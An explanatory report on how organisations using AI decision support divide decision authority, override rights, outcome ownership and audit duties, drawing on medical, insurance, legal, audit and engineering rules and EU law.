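# Who decides, who can override, who answers and who audits when professionals use AI decision support

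## The four roles and the ways responsibility becomes unclear

Decision support is software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation about a case. Radiologists use it to find abnormalities on scans, auditors to pick out unusual transactions, lawyers to search for precedents and engineers to check designs. Only the professional holds a licence, yet the software may shape the result just as much. An organisation that uses such a system (the deployer) therefore has to settle in advance who makes the decision, who may override the AI, who answers for the result, and who checks the arrangement afterwards. The company that builds the system (the developer) has its own duties, but it is rarely present when a case comes up.

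### Regulated professions and personal judgement

*Regulated professions*, from the European Commission's ESCO classification of skills and occupations, defines a profession as regulated if the law controls access to it, its scope of practice or its title. In practice this means a licence, a duty of care and a system of discipline. The licence goes to a named person who has shown the required qualifications. The duty of care obliges that person to work with the skill of a competent member of the profession, and a client harmed by carelessness can sue. Under the system of discipline, the licensing body can investigate members, attach conditions to their licences or strike them off. The combination of licensing and discipline dates back at least to 1518, when the Royal College of Physicians received a charter to license practitioners and punish malpractice.

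All of this assumes that an identifiable person formed a judgement and can defend it. People accept a physician's diagnosis, an accountant's certification or an engineer's stamp on a drawing because a licensed person answers for it. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) include legal or institutional authority among the reasons people keep an advantage over AI on some tasks, along with physical presence, interpersonal trust and tacit expert judgement.

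Regulators have so far applied the principle to AI unchanged. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers and disciplines doctors in the UK. Under its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, while anyone who helped to create, test or update a tool, whether developer, employer or doctor, stays responsible for that work. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* likewise leaves doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions. There are still few disciplinary cases. According to Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, the GMC received eight AI-related complaints about doctors in 2025, two of which went to investigation, and six more complaints in the first half of 2026. Patients who do not know that AI played a part cannot complain about it,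 so these figures are not a measure of harm.

AI advice strains this system because it often arrives before the professional has formed a view. One worker interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, said, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point." Starting from the machine's answer risks automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, though the study covered only this task.

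The law may push in the same direction. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability rules in healthcare, concludes that following the machine's recommendation can look like the safer way for doctors to limit their personal liability. If so, doctors face conflicting pressures, because the regulator asks them for independent judgement while fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to agree with the software. But this argument is about incentives and does not show how many doctors respond to them.

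### A hospital with 10,000 head scans

In this invented example, a hospital performs 10,000 head scans a year, and 500 of them show bleeding. An AI system examines every scan and flags those on which it detects a bleed. It flags 475 of the 500 scans with bleeding and 950 of the 9,500 without.

| | AI flags the scan | AI leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 475 | 25 | 500 |
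| No bleeding | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,425 | 8,575 | 10,000 |

The AI finds 95 per cent of the bleeds, but only one flag in three is correct (475 of 1,425) because scans without bleeding are 19 times as common as scans with it. A radiologist reviewing the flags should reject two out of three without dismissing any real bleeds.

One in 343 unflagged scans (25 of 8,575) shows a bleed, so a radiologist who simply agrees with the AI will be right 342 times for every error. This gives radiologists good reason to trust the system but very little practice in catching its mistakes.

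### From prediction to execution

In this hospital, the software calculates an 80 per cent chance that a scan shows a bleed. This is a prediction, a claim about what is true. The software then makes a recommendation about what to do by suggesting that a radiologist review the scan urgently and marking a suspect region. The radiologist studies the image and reports a bleed, which is the decision. Execution follows when the emergency team acts on the report, for instance by stopping the patient's blood thinners or preparing for surgery.

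*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies a different test to each stage. A prediction should be accurate and fair. A recommendation should rest on proper grounds. For a decision, the person who adopts the recommendation should exercise judgement rather than act by reflex, and should in fact be able to override it. For an execution, the actor should have authority to act, and someone should be able to undo the result. Different people are responsible for meeting these tests. A radiologist, for example, can answer for the care taken over a report, but hardly for the data the developer used to train the model.

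The stages can also merge. If the radiologist signs whatever the software suggests, the recommendation is effectively the decision. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that whoever answers for the recommendation then answers for the decision too. They draw on a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision itself when a lender relied decisively on it.

A product sold as decision support may carry out all four stages (prediction, recommendation, decision and execution) by itself. If the hospital lets the software move flagged scans to the front of the queue, for example, the software determines which patients wait longer before any radiologist opens an image. The hospital should deliberately choose how much authority to give the AI at each stage.

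It helps to distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over what happens. The two were openly separate in the finance cases in *From Tool to Agent*, where the system had authority over the consequential decision and staff had to explain it to customers.

### The four roles

Decision authority is the right to turn a recommendation into a decision that takes effect. In the invented hospital the reporting radiologist holds it.

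An override right is the right to reject, change or stop what the AI recommends or has begun. The radiologist has one because anyone who decides a case may decline advice. People who decide no cases can also have one, such as a duty manager who may switch off the automatic reordering of the queue. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between systems in which people can override an output and systems in which certain actions require human judgement first. If nobody reacts on a busy night, the output takes effect in the first kind of system, while the second kind holds those actions until somebody approves them.

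The outcome owner is the person or organisation that must answer for the result to a court, a regulator or the person affected. If a bleed is missed, the hospital is the obvious candidate, though the radiologist may also have to answer.

Audit responsibility is the duty to review, independently of the people who decided, how they made their decisions and how the cases turned out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a head-scan case much like this one, in which a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the AI's performance over time. The split makes sense because the two checks need different knowledge. A senior radiologist can see that a colleague misread an image, but detecting a slow decline in accuracy requires figures from many cases.

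One person may hold several of these roles. A radiologist in sole practice has decision authority and the override right, and is usually the outcome owner too. Combining these roles is often sensible, since the person who decides tends to know the case best. But people can't independently audit their own decisions, so even a sole practitioner needs an outside colleague as auditor.

Separating outcome ownership from the other roles is more dangerous than combining it with them. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. An outcome owner who lacks either depends entirely on other people's performance. A hospital can manage this dependence by hiring or training staff, buying better software or no longer using the software, but an individual radiologist usually cannot.

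### Four meanings of "responsible"

Discussions of AI often go wrong because people use "responsible" in different senses. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight in clinical AI. Regulatory oversight mostly concerns who supervises the others. For someone allocating roles inside an organisation, the useful distinctions are between legal liability, professional accountability, the organisation's governance duties and moral responsibility.

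Legal liability is exposure to damages or another legal penalty, which courts determine. Professional accountability is the duty to justify one's conduct to the licensing body, which may act even if nobody was harmed. Governance duties fall on the organisation, which should choose a suitable tool, train staff, monitor results and correct problems. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and no tribunal has final authority to decide that.

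Suppose one of the 25 missed bleeds leaves a patient disabled. A court might order the hospital to pay compensation while the GMC finds no fault with the radiologist. An inspector might criticise the hospital for never testing the software on its own scanners. The radiologist's colleagues might still think a more careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. These conclusions are compatible, and an agreement that only calls the radiologist "responsible" does not settle any of them.

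Individuals and their organisations can both have duties relating to the same event. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that UK financial services firms must achieve the outcomes their regulator requires, and that senior managers covered by the rules are also personally responsible for those outcomes. According to Pharmacy Business, Britain's pharmacy regulator similarly says that pharmacists remain personally accountable for their decisions and that pharmacy owners should carry out due diligence on the AI tools they provide.

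*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if an AI system misdiagnosed a patient who then died, blaming the system would be misguided, because it lacks the agency that moral responsibility requires. That leaves people and organisations, and *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) offers one way to divide responsibility among them. The designer is responsible for the AI's design and performance, the physician and the institution usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output.

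Agreement is weakest on legal liability. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, collected 761 responses for a national commission on AI in healthcare. Its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that some respondents wanted liability to rest with the professional who uses the system, others with the healthcare provider and others with the manufacturer. Between 77 and 88 per cent, depending on the group, found the liability framework insufficient or full of significant gaps, according to *AI in healthcare*, a note by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Respondents chose to take part and many have a stake in the result, so the figures are better evidence of uncertainty than of what the law provides.

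### Gap, diffusion and responsibility without control

A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no single party is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a party as responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. Suppose a patient can have emergency surgery only if both the radiologist and the surgeon support it. Each wrongly decides against it without consulting the other, and the patient dies. Neither could have secured the operation alone, so on this test neither is responsible for the death.

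Other writers use the term more loosely. Agyei's "accountability vacuum" is a failure to assign responsibilities or carry them out in practice, and it can arise even where the law is clear. A case can therefore have one kind of gap without having another. In the surgery example, a court could still hold the hospital liable for a bad procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether AI creates moral gaps at all.

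Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several parties are responsible for the same outcome, so each can point to another. Suppose the hospital asks a radiologist and an emergency physician each to check every unflagged scan, and either can recall a patient without the other's approval. Both miss the same bleed, and each insists the other should have caught it.

Jiang and Naumov argue that making more people responsible does not necessarily increase accountability, because diffusion of responsibility leads to a "circle of blame" and to the bystander effect, in which everybody leaves the problem to somebody else. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* identifies poorly defined responsibility, rather than sharing itself, as the biggest risk, but it also recommends explicit accountability that does not overlap. The hospital's double check does overlap, because two doctors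 answer for the same scans, and clearer job descriptions alone would not change that. But a second reader may also find some of the 25 missed bleeds, and a hospital could reasonably accept some diffusion in return.

Someone has responsibility without control when they are named as answerable but could not in practice have changed the outcome. Suppose the hospital makes one radiologist answerable for all 8,575 unflagged scans but allows time to open only a tenth of them. If a patient dies of a bleed visible on an unopened scan, the radiologist must answer for an error that nobody could have found in the time allowed.

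The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the term to a 2018 accident in which an Uber automated driving system failed to recognise a person with a bicycle, and the car struck and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The example is imperfect because the driver had a brake pedal and the job of watching the road, but it shows how blame can fall on the nearest human when the automated system also failed.

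Doctors' representatives fear the same result in medicine. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed the national commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong, and agreed with the commission that professionals should not have to answer for risks they cannot realistically manage.

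Responsibility without control is easy to miss because the documents name a person with a formal right to say no. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, including some to freeze customers' accounts. They argue that the lender remains accountable for the frozen accounts and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. They offer this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between such a reviewer and the organisation behind the agent.

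## What law and professional rules already settle

In most professions, a statute, court ruling or professional standard already reserves certain decisions for a licensed person, and no contract or job description can pass them to software. An organisation is therefore not free to assign the four roles as it likes. Anyone designing an arrangement should begin by finding the reserved decisions and, just as importantly, checking what the licensed person must do. Two rules that name the same decision-maker can require very different things, from little more than a signature to involvement from start to finish.

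### Health insurers that refuse to pay

American health insurers often pay for a treatment only if the doctor has obtained approval beforehand, a step called prior authorisation. The insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, now commonly with the help of AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84 per cent of 93 insurers across 16 states used AI or machine learning somewhere in the business. Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68 per cent were using or exploring AI to approve requests, but only 12 per cent to deny them.

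State legislators have concentrated on denials of care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is one of the more detailed laws. Under its text, in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If care is denied, the written notice to the provider must give the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number, so the treating doctor can call to contest the decision.

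The statute is less clear about approvals. Its ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care, which seems to let a tool approve requests automatically. But the next sentence of the statute reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination. An insurer that automates approvals in California is relying on the first reading. A tool that never recommends a denial could still breach the ban on delay by sending some requests to a slower queue.

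Maryland's HB 820 took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025). The codified version, in Counsel Stack's *15 10B 05.1*, repeats California's ban without the reference to medical necessity, so on its face it applies more broadly. Insurers must also review the tool's performance at least once a quarter. The state insurance commissioner will receive quarterly reports on whether insurers used AI in reaching adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

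Arizona's final law, summarised in the state House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, applies to advice of any kind, although early drafts of the bill dealt with AI. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorisation as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including software, nurses and outside contractors. An older Arizona law also requires a medical director who refuses prior authorisation to sign the written denial.

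Seven more states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026. The table lists them with the three earlier ones, using summaries from RISE, a conference organiser for the industry (*AI health insurance laws*, 2026), the trade publication Becker's Payer Issues (*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026), and PYMNTS (*States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*).

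| Law | In force from | Limit on the AI | What the decision must involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | May not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity | A competent licensed clinician considers the provider's recommendation, the history and the circumstances |
| Maryland HB 820 | 1 October 2025 | May not deny, delay or modify care | The tool may not replace a provider's judgement |
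| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | May not be the sole means to deny, delay or modify care | A licensed physician or health professional makes the denial |
| Arizona HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | No separate limit | The medical director reviews each denial and uses independent medical judgement |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | May not be the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade a request | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides |
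| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | May not make the decision alone | The decision reflects the patient's own circumstances |
| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | No denial on AI output alone | A qualified professional reviews the denial before it goes out |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | May not be the sole basis, or supersede a clinical peer's judgement | A licensed provider reviews and approves the denial |
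| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | No outright ban, but insurers must disclose its use | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on another source |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | May flag claims, but may not bypass the billing information submitted | A person makes or reviews every decision to pay a claim at a cheaper billing code |

RISE concludes that all seven new laws rest on the principle that an algorithm does not make the final decision on a denial. This fairly summarizes formal authority, but the laws differ in what they require of the human.

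Suppose an insurer's software recommends 200 denials a day, and one doctor has eight hours to review them, or 2.4 minutes each. The doctor reads the software's summaries, agrees every time and never opens a patient's record. Under the wording of Iowa's law, the insurer could argue that a qualified reviewer made each decision, so AI was not its sole basis. A court might well reject this, since the doctor used nothing else. In Arizona, and in Utah from January, the insurer would have to explain how a doctor who consulted only the software had exercised independent judgement. In California it would have to show that the doctor considered each patient's history, which is hard if nobody opened the records.

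Texas goes further than any of them. According to the American Medical Association, a 2025 Texas law prohibits using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", but permits AI for administrative support and fraud detection. Under that wording, a denial might be prohibited even after a doctor's careful review if the software's recommendation contributed to it.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) states that it is "not always transparent who the decision maker is". Putting a name on the denial solves that problem, but it does not prove that the person read anything. California's statute sets deadlines for decisions (five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases) but no minimum time for making them.

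Designers should work from the statutes because summaries blur these differences. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes California's law as restricting AI as the "sole means" of denying care, but the ban contains no such qualification. Designers should also check which law applies, since state insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use in place of government-run Medicare. Federal rules have let those plans use AI since 2024 if they judge necessity on the individual's circumstances and a professional with relevant expertise reviews the decision.

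### Doctors and therapists who treat patients

The rules for refusing payment are often more exact than the rules for giving treatment, and some US states have begun to legislate on both. Another Texas law, SB 1188, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they tell their patients, stay within the scope of their licence and review every record the AI creates. In Illinois, HB 1806 prohibits therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan.

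British regulators have settled less. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, held a workshop on the subject in February 2026. Its report, *Who is responsible?* (2026), treats as open questions how far professionals may rely on or ignore an AI recommendation, and who answers if a bad one causes harm. Participants wanted shared accountability, so that frontline staff do not take the blame for failures of the whole system. The GMC says that doctors answer for their decisions, but British hospitals have to work out for themselves how much checking of AI recommendations is enough.

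### American lawyers and Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which US states adapt. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies them to generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request. Under the opinion, lawyers may not rely solely on such a tool for work that calls for professional judgement. They must also verify its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.

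In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller batch, by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read the whole set. So American lawyers may sometimes check a sample, whereas a Californian insurer needs a clinician's decision on every denial. One reason may be that a lawyer who works on a case for months has further chances to notice a bad summary, while a denial affects the patient at once.

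Formal Opinion 512 also gives duties to lawyers who manage a firm, even if they don't use AI themselves. They must set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained and supervised. A lawyer should consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, for example when the lawyer uses it to evaluate the likely outcome of a lawsuit. The opinion is advisory, and each state disciplines lawyers under its own rules.

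### English lawyers and the Mazur case

English courts have examined much more closely how far a licensed lawyer can delegate work, though the case concerned delegation to people rather than software. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only an authorised person, such as a solicitor, may conduct litigation, and anyone else who does so commits a criminal offence. Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart were in a dispute with the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. They objected that an employee of the firm's solicitors was conducting the case without authorisation.

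In September 2025 the High Court ruled that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* explains that law firms might therefore have been committing crimes through routine delegation. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026).

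The appeal depended on the meaning of "carry on". According to Bevan Brittan's *Mazur Court of Appeal overturns restrictions on conduct of litigation* (2026), the judges held that these words refer to directing and controlling the tasks and being responsible for them, rather than simply doing them. A paralegal may therefore perform any task in the conduct of litigation, "provided the authorised individual retains responsibility" (judgment quoted in Crowther, Williams and Brain, *Mazur decision*, 2026). The solicitor is then the person who conducts the litigation, even if somebody else does nearly all the work.

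The judges left regulators to decide how much control a solicitor must keep. They expected some work to need a solicitor's approval in advance, and regular meetings and sampling to be enough for the rest. They also took several common tasks largely outside the restriction, including work before proceedings begin and letters to opponents. Exall (2026), a barrister, reports that the court made small revisions to the judgment in May. He also quotes an indemnity insurer who struggled to think of real situations in which the appeal had changed what was lawful. If the insurer is right, both courts essentially wanted a solicitor to be really in charge.

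The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance in June 2026 to reflect the ruling. In *Effective supervision*, the SRA expects firms to decide in advance which tasks they will delegate, and how and when a solicitor will check them. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some knowledge of every file. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample can be enough, but it should include work the supervisee has not asked the supervisor to look at. The same precaution makes sense with AI, because a senior radiologist in the invented hospital who sampled only flagged scans would never find the 25 missed bleeds.

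The regulator also gives an example of an arrangement it would reject. As Legal Futures describes it, a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months. Everyone in the firm understands that the solicitor has formal authority over the paralegals, but the solicitor sees too little of their work to exercise it.

A supervisor remains responsible even when the person supervised is more skilled. In one of the SRA's fictional cases, a solicitor who qualified three years ago supervises an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience, and the solicitor remains responsible. By the same reasoning, software that outperforms its supervisor does not acquire the supervisor's authority. However, the SRA may take action if an unauthorised person in practice determines strategy or makes the substantive decisions, so a solicitor's signature on the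 papers may not be enough.

Another fictional case resembles automation bias. Six paralegals used a detailed template to advise buyers on leases from one housing developer. The developer changed its standard lease, but the paralegals did not realise that they had to read the leases as well as the template. The partner in charge looked only at the questions they brought to her. Nobody noticed the mistake for more than five years, and the disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £15,000.

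How far Mazur extends to AI is uncertain. If conducting litigation means directing and controlling it, it should matter little whether a paralegal or a program produces the draft. The SRA's short passage on AI fits this view, since it requires appropriate human review of AI output and an authorised individual who keeps ultimate responsibility. But the SRA's model of supervision relies on supervisees to raise problems in good time, admit when they need help and discuss their work directly with the supervisor. A program can present an error with no sign of doubt, so a firm that treats AI as another paralegal may check it too little.

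### Auditors and the engagement partner

In a financial audit, the reserved decision is the opinion on the client's accounts. ISA 220 (Revised), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on managing audit quality, gives overall responsibility to the engagement partner, who leads the audit. The partner may assign tasks to others but keeps the responsibility. National standard-setters adopt their own versions of the standard.

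ISA 220 spells out this responsibility in unusual detail. The partner must be involved throughout the audit, and enough to judge whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. The partner must review the records of those judgements at suitable points during the work and, before dating the report, be satisfied from the records and from discussion with the team that the evidence supports the opinion. The accompanying guidance describes automation bias as a threat to an auditor's scepticism and warns against relying too heavily on technology.

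Suppose audit software scores a million transactions for risk and sends the 400 highest to the team. The partner does not have to examine all 400, but somebody chose the threshold that determined which evidence the team would see. If the developer set it and nobody on the team questioned it, the partner will find it hard to justify accepting the result. The choice of threshold may itself be a significant judgement that the partner has to review.

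Auditing also has the most developed independent checks of the professions considered here. In audits of listed companies, and in some others, an experienced reviewer from outside the team must evaluate the team's significant judgements, and the partner may not date the report until that review is complete. The firm must separately inspect a selection of finished audits. A hospital could use both practices as a model for audit responsibility.

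### Engineers and responsible charge

Licensed engineers in the United States put a seal on their drawings and reports. They may seal only work they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge". The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose model law guides state legislatures, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The details vary by state.

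The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets "responsible charge" strictly. Its position statement requires an engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not qualify.

The responsible charge requirement is harder to combine with AI than the rules for insurers or lawyers. A doctor in Colorado can review a recommendation after it is finished. In NSPE's view, an engineer who asks software for a complete bridge design and checks the drawings at the end has not been in responsible charge, even if the bridge is sound. The engineer would need to set the design criteria, choose or approve the main assumptions and examine the work as it develops.

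An engineer who is involved in a design from the beginning has a chance to catch errors that a final check can miss. A design based on the wrong soil data can still be consistent, and a reviewer who sees only the drawings has no reason to doubt it. For some errors, a thorough final check is worth more than loose involvement throughout. A second calculation, for example, can show that a beam is too thin, whoever chose its size.

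NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the principle to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting software to prepare design documents and had not reviewed them properly, and the client found errors in them. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the software itself. The board's opinions are advisory guidance on professional ethics, not rulings on any state's licensing law.

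### The EU's AI Act

The rules so far vary by profession, but the European Union's AI Act applies according to how a system is used. Its strictest duties cover uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, the pricing of life and health insurance, and many medical devices. Much professional decision support therefore falls outside these duties, including software that helps law firms with research or auditors with sampling.

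Article 14 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

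Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system's operation and keep its logs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer.

These articles cover overriding in detail but barely address who decides. Article 14 generally allows an output to take effect unless an overseer intervenes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, however, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act relaxes this requirement for some policing and border uses.

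None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. According to Cooley, a law firm, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that medical devices belong to the later group. A European hospital with head-scan software like the one in the example therefore has until August 2028 to appoint overseers under the Act, but its duties to patients already apply.

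The same regulation narrows the category of high-risk safety components. AI functions that only assist users or improve performance will not automatically fall into it if their failure would not endanger health or safety. A developer could not use this exception for software that detects bleeds merely by calling it an assistant, because a missed bleed could endanger the patient.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

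Article 22 of another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which in cases of contract or consent include the chance to obtain human intervention, give one's own view and contest the decision.

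In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice restricted how far an organisation can avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person at the end. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA declined to tell her how it had weighted the information behind it. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

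The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use her right to an explanation against SCHUFA, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

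Under SCHUFA, who actually makes a decision is therefore a legal question. A developer that supplies only recommendations may become the legal decision-maker if its customers rely on them strongly. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show strong reliance, because a careful professional will often agree with an accurate system.

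The judgment also leaves open how far its reasoning applies when one organisation both runs the software and makes the decision. Guidelines from European data protection authorities set a separate test for that situation, requiring meaningful rather than token human oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The doctor with 200 denials a day would struggle to meet this standard, even with full formal authority to refuse each one.

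### What remains for the organisation to decide

Most of these rules settle who decides. They are much less complete on who can override, who answers and who audits. In several, the right to override is only implied by the power to decide, and there is no procedure for using it. In the table, "open" means that the rule does not settle the role, so the organisation must settle it or look to other law.

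| Rule | Decision authority | Override right | Outcome owner | Audit responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A competent licensed clinician, for every denial | Follows from the clinician's authority; procedure open | The notice names the clinician, and the state can penalise the insurer; liability to the patient open | The insurer reviews the tool and the state may inspect it; who reviews it inside the insurer is open |
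| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director, for denials | Follows from the director's authority; procedure open | The director signs refusals of prior authorisation; the rest open | Open |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer, with the client consulted on significant decisions | Follows from the duty to verify; procedure open | The lawyer and the firm's managers, for professional conduct; liability open | Managers set policy and supervise; independent review open |
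| Mazur and the SRA guidance | The authorised individual directs and controls, but may delegate tasks | The supervisor; procedure depends on the risk | The authorised individual and the firm, before the regulator | The firm needs proportionate audit measures; who carries them out is open |
| ISA 220 | The engagement partner | The partner, through direction and review | The partner, for the quality of the audit | An outside reviewer for some audits, and inspections by the firm |
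| Responsible charge | The engineer who seals the work | The same engineer, throughout the design | The same engineer, for professional conduct; liability open | Open |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Open, except for biometric matches | Overseers must be able to override and stop the system; who they are is open | Open | The deployer monitors and keeps logs; independent review open |
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | A human with real influence, unless an exception applies | The person affected can often demand human intervention; who provides it is open | Open | Open |

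## Choosing how much authority the AI gets at each step

Rules that reserve a decision for a licensed person mostly leave open what software may do around that decision. In the invented hospital, a radiologist reports on the scans, but the hospital must still choose whether the AI may reorder the queue, draft the report or page the emergency team. A single setting for the whole product would be too strict for some steps and too loose for others, so the hospital should list the steps and choose a level of authority for each.

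### Five levels and two boundaries

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November, proposes a scale for clinical AI that suits choosing how much authority the AI gets at each step.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | Who authorises the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supplies information | A person decides and acts |
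| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends | A person decides and acts |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to carry out | A person approves each case before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Carries out the action within set limits | Nobody approves the individual case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | Nobody approves the individual case |

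The AI's level of authority depends mainly on whether it can carry out the action and whether a person authorises the action in each case. Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale.

The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2. At A1, a doctor who accepts the AI's advice still has to write the order. At A2, the order is already written and only needs to be released, so Liu and Liu require explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation. Agreeing then becomes easier than refusing, because one click sends the order and rejecting it may mean writing another.

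The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the AI acts without anyone approving the case at the time. People still set the limits in advance, but they may not see the case until something has happened to the patient. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition at about the same point, where advice becomes delegated execution.

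Utah may write a similar boundary into law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the state's AI policy office posted a draft on 24 November that sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision. A directive system can act before the clinician does, but only within a written protocol that already has approval. The draft calls a system "integrated autonomous" if it makes diagnoses, gives treatment or issues prescriptions and no clinician meaningfully reviews them.

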